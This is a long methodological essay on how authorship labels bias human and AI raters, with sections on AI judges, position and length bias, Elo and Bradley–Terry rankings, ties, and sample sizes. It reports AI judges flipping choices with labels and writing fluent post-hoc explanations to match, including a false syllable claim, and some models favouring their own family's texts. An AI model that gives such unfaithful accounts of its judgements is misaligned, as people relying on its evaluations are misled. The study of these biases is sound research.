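| People (30 to 33 per arm) | 46.7% | 38.7% | 18.2% |
| AI models (about 37 runs per arm) | 37.1% | 28.9% | 63.9% |

AI raters chose the rule-breaking text more than twice as often when it carried the human label. The 35-point gap is about the same as their average over all 30 exercises, so having a definite rule to apply didn't reduce the label's effect. GPT-4o Mini even praised the rule-breaking text for leaving out the letter.

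The models may have relied on the label because they couldn't check the rule properly, since language models are known to be bad at tasks that involve individual letters. A haiku comparison is harder to excuse. With the labels swapped, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a poem by another AI model, Mistral Nemo, and explained that it kept more closely to the pattern of five, seven and five syllables. That claim is false, because the poem has four lines and Queneau's haiku, in Wright's translation, fits the pattern exactly. The syllable count may not be why Gemini chose the poem, though, since models write these explanations after choosing.

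People did the opposite, choosing GPT-4's text less often when it was labelled human. Of the 30 blind raters, 14 picked the version that broke the rule, so Haverals and Martin are too generous in their view that people kept applying it. It is easy to check a paragraph for *e*s, but many raters evidently didn't, or didn't mind finding them.

The drop from 38.7% to 18.2% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is a little under two standard errors and is the most extreme negative result among 30 exercises. A safer conclusion is that the human label, which normally helped GPT-4's texts by about 14 points, didn't help this one. We would expect this if at least some raters checked the rule and then stopped relying on the label.

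### True posts and false posts

Researchers can also compare the label's effect with whether the text is true. In spring 2024, 433 people in China rated the credibility of eight short health posts on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 had written all eight, basing four on sound science and four on debunked rumours. The survey software randomly chose which posts carried a red warning that the text was AI-generated.

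The warning lowered the credibility of the true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of the false posts by 0.71. Readers rated the true posts about 0.8 points above the false ones without the warning, but 0.09 points below them with it. An analyst who averaged over all eight posts would have reported that the label increased credibility by a quarter of a point and missed that readers no longer rated the true posts higher.

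The label seems to have made people rely less on the text. A simple belief about AI's reliability can't explain the result, because it would lead readers to mark every labelled post down if they thought AI made a lot of mistakes, or up if they thought it was accurate. When a human wrote the post, a breathless tone may suggest a crank and a measured tone may suggest knowledge, but tone means little if a chatbot can produce any tone on request. Discounting it for that reason is fairly sensible, but the posts were the same with and without the label, so the clues readers discounted were still useful.

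Readers with a more negative view of AI marked the labelled true posts down further. They were also less inclined to believe the labelled rumours about food safety, although the label still made those rumours more credible to them.

Eight posts on two health topics are a small sample, and other results are mixed. Li and Yang (2024) found that AI labels could slightly raise the perceived accuracy of misinformation. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 respondents, in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the political news posts that came with them.

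### What the question allows

The wording of the question determines which uses of a label are legitimate.

Raters who are asked which answer is more accurate can fairly use the label as evidence about errors they can't check. The British readers in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* were judging accuracy, and few could have verified an article about universal basic income on the spot. But valuing human effort is not a reason to call an answer accurate.

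When raters are asked which answer they would rather receive, they can consider the risk of hidden errors and whether they want to hear from a person. A label gap may then reflect their preferences rather than a bias.

When raters judge which answer is better written, almost everything they need is on the page, so it is a sign of misjudgement if the authorship label changes their ratings. Literature may be an exception. Haverals and Martin describe a 1991 experiment in which readers found the same metaphors more meaningful when they believed that a famous poet, not a computer program, had written them. If a metaphor needs someone to have meant it, those readers were responding to a real difference. The critic Roland Barthes, who argued that authorship should be irrelevant to interpretation, would have called their response a bias. An experiment can't settle that dispute, but the dispute hardly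 arises when the text is an explanation of contract law.

Many studies simply ask which answer is "better". Each rater then decides what that means, and the researchers can't tell which kind of label effect they have measured. They could instead assign the three specific questions at random. Suppose the label gap is 4 points for writing, 12 for accuracy and 20 for the answer people would rather receive. The 4 points would be a rough estimate of misjudgement, and the rise to 12 would suggest that beliefs about hidden errors add about 8. The further rise to 20 would suggest that people also care who the author is. (These figures are invented, and the subtraction assumes that the effects simply add up.)

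Even without labels, readers can rank the same texts differently depending on what they are asked. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) presented the same financial advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online forum. Participants found the forum style more readable than the AI style, but thought its author knew less.

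### Telling the explanations apart

The letter-*e* exercise suggests a test that includes some answers raters can check completely, such as a sum or a text with a word limit. If the label gap disappears for these answers but persists for others, raters were probably using the label to guess at hidden errors. If it persists when raters have clearly done the check, they are misjudging the text or choosing the human answer for other reasons.

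Another test is to tell raters the error rates. Half could learn that the AI got 10% of similar questions wrong and the experts 20%, and the other half could learn the reverse. Raters who use the label as evidence should prefer the AI in the first group and the experts in the second, while those who value a human author may prefer the experts in both. Researchers also need to ask what raters believe, because people don't always accept a stated record. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of lie detection, participants' opinion of the AI was only about 0.3 standard deviations lower in the low-accuracy condition than in the high-accuracy condition. If researchers ask about beliefs after the choices, raters may invent a belief to justify what they chose. Bohren and colleagues checked for this by offering half of the employers in their study a large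 reward for accurate guesses, and the guesses hardly changed.

Researchers can also vary the stated author's expertise, not just whether the author is a human or an AI. Someone who wants the most reliable answer should prefer a specialist AI system to a random member of the public, and someone who wants a human author should prefer the member of the public. Kapadia and colleagues came close to this design with 285 American adults, some of whom saw advice with the wrong label. Advice in the AI style gained most from the certified planner's label, which raised its rated quality by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no label. The forum label also implies human authors, so this suggests expertise mattered more than being human. But the comparison was exploratory, and ratings of how well the advice fitted the situation rose almost as much under the correct AI label, so part of the gain may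 come from having any label.

Haverals and Martin changed the labels shown to their AI raters to "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The label gap was still about 20 points, compared with 23 for the plainest wording. If the raters had been using the label as evidence of skill, the award should have narrowed the gap more.

Whether a label effect counts as a bias in people may depend on the task. The meta-analysis found no penalty for AI compared with non-experts, which is consistent with raters wanting reliability. But a poem has few hidden errors for an expert to avoid, so the readers who penalised AI in Raj and colleagues' creative writing experiments probably either misjudged the text or wanted a human author.

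## AI models as raters

Testing a new label wording costs much less with AI models than with people. Haverals and Martin paid each person $4.50 for five comparisons and two attention checks, or 90 cents per usable choice. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, collected 25,920 marks from three AI models for $47.66, less than a fifth of a cent each. Experts are even more expensive. Salinas and colleagues had an AI model judge 42,652 pairs of legal answers, which would have taken professors over 530 hours at 45 seconds per pair. OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval, where one human comparison takes over an hour.

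An AI rater doesn't tire or need debriefing, and it can go through all three arms because each request starts with no memory of the last. Most of the protocol still applies. Researchers have to balance the sides, set exclusion rules in advance and remove the author's identity from everything they send, including file names. They should ask the model to guess the source in a separate request, because asking alongside the choice would reveal that one text came from an AI.

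A thousand requests to one model are more like a thousand questions to one person than a survey of a thousand people. They show precisely how that model rates those texts under that prompt, but another model may rate them differently.

### Queneau again, with AI raters

Haverals and Martin gave 13 models the same pairs and labels that their human raters saw. In a second experiment, they added GPT-4. All 14 models wrote their own versions of the 30 styles, then judged every version against Queneau's, producing 17,596 valid judgements.

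| Raters | Blind | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Label gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4's texts | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, GPT-4's texts | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, texts by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The 13 models split almost evenly when they saw no labels. With correct labels, they chose Queneau 70% of the time, which would look like a clear win for the human writer.

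All 13 models favoured the human label. The published effect sizes convert to gaps ranging from about 20 points for Llama 4 Maverick to about 68 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Haverals and Martin write that every model was substantially more biased than people. But each model made only about 90 judgements per arm, so Maverick's gap has a margin of error of about 15 points and could easily be as small as the gap for people.

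Haverals and Martin also describe the models' label effect as 2.5 times as large as the human one. The models still favoured the human label when both labels were reworded, but people saw only the original wording, so the comparison applies only to that wording. In *Label Over Logic?*, however, source cues swayed people's judgements of flawed arguments more than they swayed the models'.

In the second experiment, the same model judged the same two texts with correct and with swapped labels in 5,846 cases, and its choice changed in 32.5% of them. Since the AI share rose by 25.8 points when the labels were swapped, the model must have picked the text labelled human both times in about 29% of cases, and the text labelled AI both times in about 3%. Random inconsistency would cause switches in both directions, so it can't explain much of the 32.5%.

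### Reasons that follow the choice

For the Cockney exercise, AI raters chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs when the labels were correct and in 35 of 39 when it was labelled human. Each model also explained its choices. One dismissed GPT-4's version as "standard English with occasional slang" under the correct labels, but called it "more natural and less forced" when the labels were swapped.

Haverals and Martin had three AI models code the explanations from the second experiment for six kinds of argument. When a model discussed a formal rule under both labellings, it switched to using the argument in favour of the other text 30% of the time. For arguments about clarity, the figure was only 9%. Between 85% and 97% of the switches, depending on the kind of argument, favoured the text labelled human. Two people had tested the coding scheme on 98 cases. They agreed well on whether an explanation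 mentioned a formal rule, but poorly on whether it mentioned originality.

These results are a good reason not to treat a fluent explanation as proof of a fair judgement. Someone who read only one of the two Cockney explanations would find a plausible point about dialect and no sign that the label had affected the judgement.

The explanations can't show how the label changed the choice, because the models wrote them after choosing. When a choice flipped, at least one argument flipped with it 96% of the time, compared with about 1% when the choice stayed the same. That is what would happen if the label affected only the choice and the model then defended its pick. Haverals and Martin acknowledge that the explanations don't directly reveal how the models decided, but they also conclude that the bias operates "beyond the level of the choice itself", which this evidence can't establish. A better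 test would be to ask models to score each text on dialect or clarity without choosing between them.

### A named source

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, then rate how much they agreed with each one. Every model rated every statement ten times, once with no source and nine times with different stated sources, for 192,000 ratings. With no source, average agreement was above 90%.

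Naming "an LLM" as the source lowered agreement by less than one percentage point in three of the models and raised it by 0.6 points in the fourth, OpenAI's o3-mini. Naming "a person" also lowered agreement slightly in the first three. The university's press release on AlphaGalileo, *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, quotes Spitale on a "built-in distrust of machine-generated content", but differences this small are weak evidence for that.

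Nationality mattered much more. When the stated source was "a person from China", agreement by the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner fell by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence was 85% when the stated source was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, so it was apparently assessing whether the statement suited the speaker instead of assessing the argument.

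The release advises running each judgement with and without the source, a check that costs almost nothing with an AI rater.

### Newer judges

The models in both studies are now old. Popov tested three models from autumn 2026, changing only the file name. The models scored the writing in 90 AI-written texts from 0 to 10, under file names that credited an AI model, a person such as "Sergey" or "Chen", or nobody.

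| Judge | AI name compared with human name | Own family's texts, no author named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.11 | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.13 | +0.55 |

The last column shows how far each judge's scores for texts from its own model family differed from the scores predicted by the judge's overall severity and the writer's overall quality.

Even a small penalty for an AI name can affect which text wins, because these judges are very consistent. In an earlier experiment by Popov, GPT-6.1 Sol's repeated marks for the same file mostly stayed within 0.3 of their average. If it chose between two equally good texts by comparing such marks, a penalty of 0.11 would make it pick the one with the human name roughly 70% of the time. The effect would be smaller where the texts differ in quality.

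Averages also hide differences between documents. In that earlier experiment, which used four documents Popov had written, Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked a sample exam answer 0.75 higher under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, but a book extract 0.56 lower. The effect can also depend on how the judge receives the file. A "Claude" file name raised Claude's mark for the exam answer by 0.69 in the main set-up, made no difference in a second, and lowered it by 0.28 when the file was uploaded. A judge that shows no label bias in one piece of software may therefore show it in another.

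In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested labels that did not name a specific model. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated sets of 20 story ingredients that they or other models had picked from a fixed list of 200 sentences, so prose style could not reveal which model had made the selection. The same sets scored about 0.4 points higher out of 7 when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model", and the difference went in the same direction for all ten models.

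### What remains without labels

AI judges have other biases that hiding the author doesn't remove, such as a preference for whichever text comes first or second. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* re-analyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. In one set of comparisons GPT-3.5 chose the second text about nine times in ten, while in another Llama 3.1 70B chose the first 92% of the time. Showing every pair in both orders stops this position bias from favouring either the human or the AI text, but the bias still moves the share of choices going to AI text towards 50%.

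Length bias is harder to correct than position bias, because a longer answer is still longer when the order is swapped. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) describes work by Ye and colleagues in which an AI judge preferred an answer that had been lengthened without adding content. But one of the four judges compared in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) showed no preference for longer answers.

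An AI judge may also favour AI writing in general. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The models showed little extra preference for their own writing over other models' (1.9 points, 95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

Popov's results suggest that some newer models favour texts from their own family, though marks for AI-written essays may not predict choices between AI and human descriptions. Using a judge from another company guards against that bias, but not against a preference for AI text that models from different companies share. Such a preference isn't universal, since the blind AI raters in the Queneau experiment rated GPT-4's texts less favourably than people did.

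A model that rates its own work highly isn't necessarily biased. Kimi K2.6, one of Chae and colleagues' judges, gave its own selections 4.88 on average and everyone else's 3.79, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluding two judges that barely distinguished between selections, Chae and colleagues found that judges had no overall preference for their own unlabelled work.

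### Measuring position errors without an answer key

Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, estimates how often a judge errs when nobody knows which text is really better. The judge sees every pair in both orders. If it errs with probability *e* each time, it contradicts itself with probability

2 × *e* × (1 − *e*)

A judge that contradicts itself on 18% of pairs would therefore have an error rate of 10%.

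Li estimates *e* from a ranking of all the texts. A text gets +1 for each other text it beats in both orders, −1 for each it loses to in both, and 0 for each comparison where the judge contradicts itself. With three texts, a perfect judge produces scores of 2, 0 and −2. If the judge contradicts itself only on the best and worst texts, the scores are 1, 0 and −1. Li adds up the differences from the perfect scores, simulates judges with different error rates, and picks the rate that best matches how the total changes as the number of texts grows.

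To allow for position bias, let *e*₁ be the error rate when the better text comes first and *e*₂ the rate when it comes second. A judge biased toward the first text has a low *e*₁ and a high *e*₂. Li's scores can't separate the two rates with only one comparison in each order, because swapping *e*₁ and *e*₂ leaves the probability of every score unchanged. Li solves this by repeating the comparisons, with more repeats in one order than in the other.

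There is a simpler way if researchers keep the raw answers, because a contradiction can take two forms:

first text chosen both times: (1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂

second text chosen both times: *e*₁ × (1 − *e*₂)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *e*₂ − *e*₁. Suppose a judge sees 400 pairs and picks the first text both times in 95 of them and the second both times in 15. The difference is 80 out of 400, so its error rate is 20 points higher when the better text comes second. (Here *e*₁ is 5% and *e*₂ is 25%.)

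Li applied the method to six models from 2024 and 2025, using texts such as short poems, advertising slogans and research abstracts. The two error rates were generally similar, so these models had no strong overall preference for either position.

The method assumes that every pair is equally hard and that errors are independent. Neither assumption quite holds, because close pairs cause more contradictions, and Li ran the models with very little randomness, so a repeated request will often repeat the same mistake. A more basic problem is that the method measures only consistency. A judge that always picks the longer answer, or always the AI answer, never contradicts itself and so gets an error rate of zero.

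### Checking a judge against people

Finding those errors requires comparing the model's choices with human choices on the same pairs. Salinas and colleagues made this comparison before they let Llama 4 Maverick replace their law professors as raters. They told it to act as an experienced contracts professor, to weigh accuracy, clarity and usefulness to a student, and to ignore any sign of who had written an answer.

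The professors had already judged 754 different pairs. For each professor, the researchers took the majority of the other professors' votes on each pair, dropping ties. They then counted how often that professor agreed with the majority, and how often Maverick did on the same pairs. Maverick agreed about as often as the professor with the highest agreement, and more often than most of the professors.

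This test is sensible because it compares the judge with what a human colleague achieves rather than with perfect agreement. However, each majority is based on only a few votes, since 2,918 judgements over 754 pairs average fewer than four per pair, including the one removed.

An AI judge can also reach high agreement with professors by favouring AI answers. The median professor chose the AI answer over a colleague's in about 76% of comparisons. If three professors each chose it 75% of the time, independently of each other, their majority would favour it in 84% of pairs. A judge that always picked the AI answer would then agree with the majority 84% of the time, while a fourth such professor would agree only 67% of the time. Real professors' votes aren't independent, and some of the 754 pairs are between two AI answers, where favouring AI can't decide the choice. Nothing suggests that Maverick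 always picked the AI answer, but an overall agreement rate can't rule it out.

A judge's bias toward AI answers can distort the results much more in one set of pairs than in another. Suppose people prefer the AI answer in 75 of 100 pairs, and a judge agrees with them on all 75 but on only 10 of the other 25. Its agreement with people is fairly high, at 85%, and it picks the AI answer in 90% of pairs. If the next set of answers is evenly matched and the judge behaves the same way, it will pick the AI answer in 80% of pairs, while people would pick it in 50%.

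Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for pairs where people preferred the AI answer and pairs where they preferred the reference answer, along with how often the judge itself chose the AI answer. These figures won't reveal a bias that the judge shares with people. The professors tended to choose longer answers, for example, so a judge biased toward length would have agreed with them more often.

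Human raters must also vote before they see the AI judge's verdicts. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes experiments in which people who saw a model's answer before making their own judgement tended to go along with it, even when it was clearly wrong. Asking experts to approve an AI judge's verdicts will therefore make the judge look better than it is.

A successful check of an AI judge applies only to the task and the kinds of answer tested. Chae and colleagues found that Maverick was one of the two least discerning of their ten judges, with at least 81% of its marks falling on two adjacent scores, though they asked for marks instead of choices between answers. Salinas and colleagues validated Maverick on answers by professors and two Google systems from 2025, then used it to rank newer models, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first. Maverick comes from a different company than the models it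 ranked, which avoids favoritism toward its own company's models, but the newer models may write in ways that appeal to an AI judge more than to a professor. A few hundred votes from the professors on the new answers would test that.

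## What a preference margin means

A comparison study usually summarizes its result in one number, whether the raters are professors or AI models. If raters choose the AI answer in 60% of comparisons and the reference answer in 40%, the AI share is 60% and the preference margin is +20 points. The odds of choosing the AI answer are 60 to 40, or 1.5. On the Elo scale from chess, the AI answer is about 70 points ahead.

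| AI share (no ties) | Preference margin | Odds | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 55% | +10 | 1.22 | 35 |
| 60% | +20 | 1.50 | 70 |
| 75% | +50 | 3.00 | 191 |
| 90% | +80 | 9.00 | 382 |

A model's Elo lead over another is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its odds of winning. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which ranks image and video generators by public vote, gives the example of a model rated 1200 against one rated 1100. The higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time.

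The same gain in win rate adds more Elo points near the top of the scale than in the middle. Going from 50% to 55% adds 35 points, while going from 90% to 95% adds 130. A company that wants its progress to look steady near the top will therefore prefer to report Elo, and one that wants a human baseline to look close will prefer percentages.

### From one pair to a ranking

A study with several AI systems and several human writers needs one scale for all of them. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each contestant *i* has a positive strength *π*ᵢ, and

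probability that *i* beats *j* = *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ)

If the AI has strength 3 and the human writer has strength 2, the AI wins 3/(3 + 2), or 60%, of the time. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 20 would give the same result. The log-odds of a win equal the difference between the logarithms of the two strengths, and Elo ratings use the same curve in different units. A program searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website that ranks AI models this way, using votes from visitors who compare two anonymous answers.

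The model can predict the results of comparisons that were never made. If the AI beats Professor A with odds of 1.5, and Professor A beats Professor B with odds of 2, the AI should beat Professor B with odds of 3, an AI share of 75%. In the contract law study, no professor's answer was compared with another professor's, so their ranking relative to each other comes entirely from how they did against the same AI systems.

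Pooling different kinds of comparison can also change a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM did almost equally well against the professors, but NotebookLM won only about 40% of its direct comparisons with Gemini. The Bradley–Terry ranking by Salinas and colleagues uses both kinds of comparison and puts Gemini first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third.

These figures don't fit a single scale of strength very well. If NotebookLM wins only 40% of its comparisons with Gemini, it should have trailed Gemini by about six points against the professors, but it trailed by one. Some of that difference may be chance. But a system can also do well against one kind of opponent and badly against another, which a single strength score can't represent.

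The model assumes that a contestant's strength is the same for every question and every rater, and that choices are independent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) adds that the comparisons must be an unbiased sample and that a chain of matches must link every contestant to every other. If a professor could pick the questions, the sample would be biased, and the advantage from picking easy ones would look like skill in the ranking.

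### What 60% leaves out

An AI share measures how often the AI answer wins, but not by how much. Suppose raters also marked each answer out of ten, and the AI answer was one mark better in 60 pairs and five marks worse in the other 40. The AI answers would have a margin of +20 but be 1.4 marks worse on average.

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts rate GPT-5's work in the comparisons it had lost. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. Roughly half were acceptable but weaker than the human's work. Each of these counts as one loss in the preference margin. For a business deciding whether to send the work out unchecked, the 3% could easily matter more than the margin.

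Graded verdicts recover some of this. *Before the Action* (2026), which compares hypotheses written by AI models, uses an AI judge to rate whether one set is better or significantly better than the other. A significant win scores 1, an ordinary win 0.75, a tie 0.5, an ordinary loss 0.25, and a significant loss 0. An AI with 60 ordinary wins and 40 significant losses would therefore score 45%, even though it won 60 of 100 comparisons. These weights are a choice, and "significantly better" may not be exactly twice as far from a tie as "better".

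The share also doesn't show how much raters differ. A 60% share could mean that 100 raters each picked the AI answer in 60% of pairs, or that 60 raters always picked it and 40 never did. Switching to AI answers would mildly please all of a tutoring service's students in the first case, but annoy 40% of them in the second. Reporting the share for each rater distinguishes these cases. The law professors all leaned towards AI, so they were closer to the first case.

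Agreement between raters can show whether they prefer the same AI answers. If professors each picked Gemini's answer 76% of the time but otherwise chose independently, two of them would agree on 0.76² + 0.24², or about 63%, of pairs. They actually agreed on about 77% of pairs for policy questions and 65% to 68% for the other three types. So the professors seem to have had similar opinions of particular answers to policy questions, but perhaps only slightly similar opinions of answers to the other types.

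Salinas and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the professors applied a shared professional standard. They compare agreement on each pair of answers with the smallest agreement that the pair's AI share *p* allows, which is |1 − 2*p*|, and treat any systematic excess as evidence. The 63% is a fairer baseline, because agreement can never fall below its minimum and automatically exceeds it whenever at least two judges are on each side. For example, if four judges split two against two, the minimum is zero but one third of the possible pairs of judges agree, so even this evenly divided vote counts as an excess.

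### What to do with a tie

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that GPT‑5.2 Thinking beat or tied professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. Later models have passed that score, but the announcement is unusually useful because it also gives the rate of clear wins, 49.8%. The two figures imply 21.1% ties and 29.1% losses, from which the same judgements can produce four different results.

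| How a tie counts | GPT‑5.2's result | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| As a win | 70.9% | 155 |
| Left out | 63.1% | 93 |
| As half a win | 60.4% | 73 |
| As nothing | 49.8% | −1 |

OpenAI also lists a "no ties" figure of 61.0%, close to what counting halves would give.

Counting ties as wins also affects comparisons between models. Only 3.3% of GPT‑5's comparisons were ties, so from GPT‑5 to GPT‑5.2 Thinking the score rose by 32 points with ties counted as wins, but by 14 points in clear wins alone. GPT‑5.2 Pro leads GPT‑5.2 Thinking by 3 points with ties counted as wins and by 10 points in clear wins.

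The preference margin is harder to inflate. GPT‑5.2's is 49.8 − 29.1 = +20.7, and it stays the same if each side gets half of the ties. If a study reports the margin and the percentage of ties, readers can calculate the other figures.

A tie is weak evidence that the two contestants are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 160,000 votes between AI models, of which 30% to 40% were ties. How close the two models were in overall rating had almost no bearing on whether a vote was a tie, while the type of question mattered more. GPT‑4.1 rated 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity, and ties were 37% more likely on the very easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Ranking systems that ignored ties predicted later votes slightly better than systems that used them, even when the later votes included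 ties.

These were votes between two AI models, and an AI model rated the questions, so the figures may not carry over to human reference answers, but the mechanism surely does. If a study asks when the Second World War ended, both answers will be right and raters will call a tie. Enough such questions will shrink any margin towards zero.

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where people vote on AI answers about scientific literature, in effect counts each tie as half a win for each side. *Before the Action* uses an extension by Davidson that gives ties their own parameter. With only two contestants, that extension gives the same ratio of strengths as leaving out the ties, so the GPT‑5.2 result would be a margin of 93 Elo points under Davidson's method and 73 under *SciArena*'s. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP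 Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings do poorly when a large fraction of comparisons are ties.

### Disagreement shrinks the margin

Raters sometimes pick the worse answer, and this pulls the AI share towards 50%. Suppose every pair has one better answer, and each rater finds it with probability *r*, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

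agreement = *r*² + (1 − *r*)²

GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, which gives an *r* of about 0.82. (This is approximate, because of the way that figure counts ties.)

Now let *t* be the fraction of pairs in which the AI answer is truly better. Raters choose the AI answer when it is better and they notice, or when it is worse and they don't:

AI share = *t* × *r* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *r*)

With an *r* of 0.82, an observed share of 60% corresponds to a true share *t* of about 65%. Random mistakes multiply the true margin by 2*r* − 1, or about 0.65, so an observed margin of +20 points corresponds to a true margin of roughly +31. They can't change which side is ahead, and a true share of 50% stays at 50%.

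The way a study combines votes therefore changes its result. If three such raters judge each pair, their majority vote is right about 92% of the time. The AI share then rises from 60% to 63% with the same texts and the same kind of rater.

I wouldn't take the 65% too literally. Under this model, even an AI that wrote the better answer every time would have a share of only 82%. Yet the AI systems in the contract law study won 97% of comparisons with the weakest professor, although on most types of question the professors agreed with each other no more than GDPval's graders did. Evidently *r* is much higher when one answer is plainly bad and lower when the two are close. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that GDPval's graders agreed most about the weakest models.

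The correction also assumes that raters disagree because some of them are wrong, but some disagreement is a difference of taste. If 60% of readers prefer a brisk explanation and 40% prefer a patient one, 60% is the true preference rate, and correcting it to 65% would overstate the preference.

### Writing down the expected results

A study with labels produces several shares, and researchers can easily explain any set of them afterwards. They can guard against this by writing down what each explanation predicts before collecting data. The table assumes that quality and labels each shift the AI share by 10 points when they have any effect, and that the two effects add together as in the three-arm design.

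| Explanation | Blind | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effects | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Better reference answer only | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Label effect only | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Better AI answer, with a label penalty | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Better reference answer, with a label penalty | 40% | 30% | 50% |

An AI share of 40% under correct labels fits both the second and third rows. A share of 50% under correct labels is easier to misread because it looks like a draw. It may be one, or the AI answer may be better and the label may have cancelled its lead.

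Blind comparison alone is also incomplete, because a blind share of 40% shows that the reference answer is better but not whether labels would lower the AI answer's share further. Any two of the three columns are enough to tell these five rows apart, and the third serves as a check.

Real results fit the rows less neatly. The Queneau raters produced 55.3%, 47.8% and 61.5%, which follows the fourth row's pattern at a bit over half its strength. Some results may fit no row. If an AI label attracts raters, as it attracted some car buyers to dealers, the share under correct labels will exceed the blind share. Researchers who think this is possible should add a row for it in advance.

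### How many choices a study needs

To tell an AI share of 55% from 50%, a study needs about 780 independent choices. This follows the usual convention of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number needed is roughly

2 / (difference from 50%)²

with the difference as a fraction, here 0.05. Halving the difference quadruples the number, so telling 52% from 50% takes about 4,900 choices.

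Comparing two arms takes more choices because both shares are uncertain. Detecting the difference between a share of 45% with correct labels and 55% with swapped labels takes about 390 independent choices per arm. If researchers instead compared the correct-label arm with a blind arm at 50%, the same label effect would produce a difference of only 5 points, and they would need about 1,560 choices per arm. This is a strong practical reason to swap labels if researchers only want to measure the label effect.

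Choices are rarely independent, since one rater's choices resemble each other. If two choices by the same rater have a correlation of *ρ*, and each rater makes *m* choices, the study needs more choices by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With a *ρ* of 0.1, detecting 55% works out as follows.

| Choices per rater | Choices needed | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 5 | 1,090 | 220 |
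| 20 | 2,260 | 113 |
| 100 | 8,500 | 85 |

Asking each rater for five choices is an efficient way to reduce the number of raters needed. Going from 20 to 100 choices per rater saves 28 raters but requires more than 6,000 extra choices in total. The study needs at least about 78 raters, however many choices each one makes.

The same formula applies to pairs of texts. If 30 raters judge each pair and their choices on the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.9, and the study needs about 3,000 choices spread over 100 pairs. If choices are correlated within both raters and pairs, the two increases roughly add up. The value of *ρ* has to come from a pilot study or earlier data, and a higher value is worth trying in case that estimate is too low.

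Small groups also need a suitable confidence interval. Only one of 30 blind raters (3.3%) chose GPT-4's version of Queneau's "Hesitation". The textbook formula gives a 95% interval from −3% to 10%, but a share can't be negative. Salinas and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. For "Hesitation", it runs from about 1% to 17%.

### "No significant difference" is not parity

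Suppose 45 of 100 raters choose the AI answer. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 55%. The difference isn't significant because the interval includes 50%, but it also includes 36%, which would be a strong preference for the human answer. The result is therefore consistent with either no preference or a strong one.

Defining parity as a non-significant difference makes parity easier to claim with fewer raters, because a small study is less likely to detect a real difference. The 2018 claim that Microsoft's translation system had matched professionals relied on this definition.

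The contract law study errs in the same direction. Salinas and colleagues describe the AI systems as on par with the best professor, against whom the AI share was about 49%. But 2,918 comparisons among sixteen professors average at most 182 each, so the margin of error for a typical professor is at least 7 points. The true share could be 42% or 56%. The same votes also determined which professor was best, and whoever comes top has usually had some luck as well as skill, so the AI systems' true share against that professor is probably a little higher than measured.

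To show parity, researchers must decide beforehand how small a difference would be too small to matter. This is the *equivalence margin*, which has nothing to do with the preference margin except the name. They might say that any AI share between 45% and 55% is as good as equal, which is a preference margin between −10 and +10. After the study, they calculate a 90% interval and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside those limits. (The usual method is two one-sided tests at 5% each, which is why the interval is 90% and not 95%.)

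If the true share is exactly 50%, about 860 independent choices give an 80% chance of showing that it lies within the limits. Tightening the limits to 48% and 52% raises the number needed to about 5,400. A school that would be happy for the AI to win and only wants to rule out a share below 45% needs about 620.

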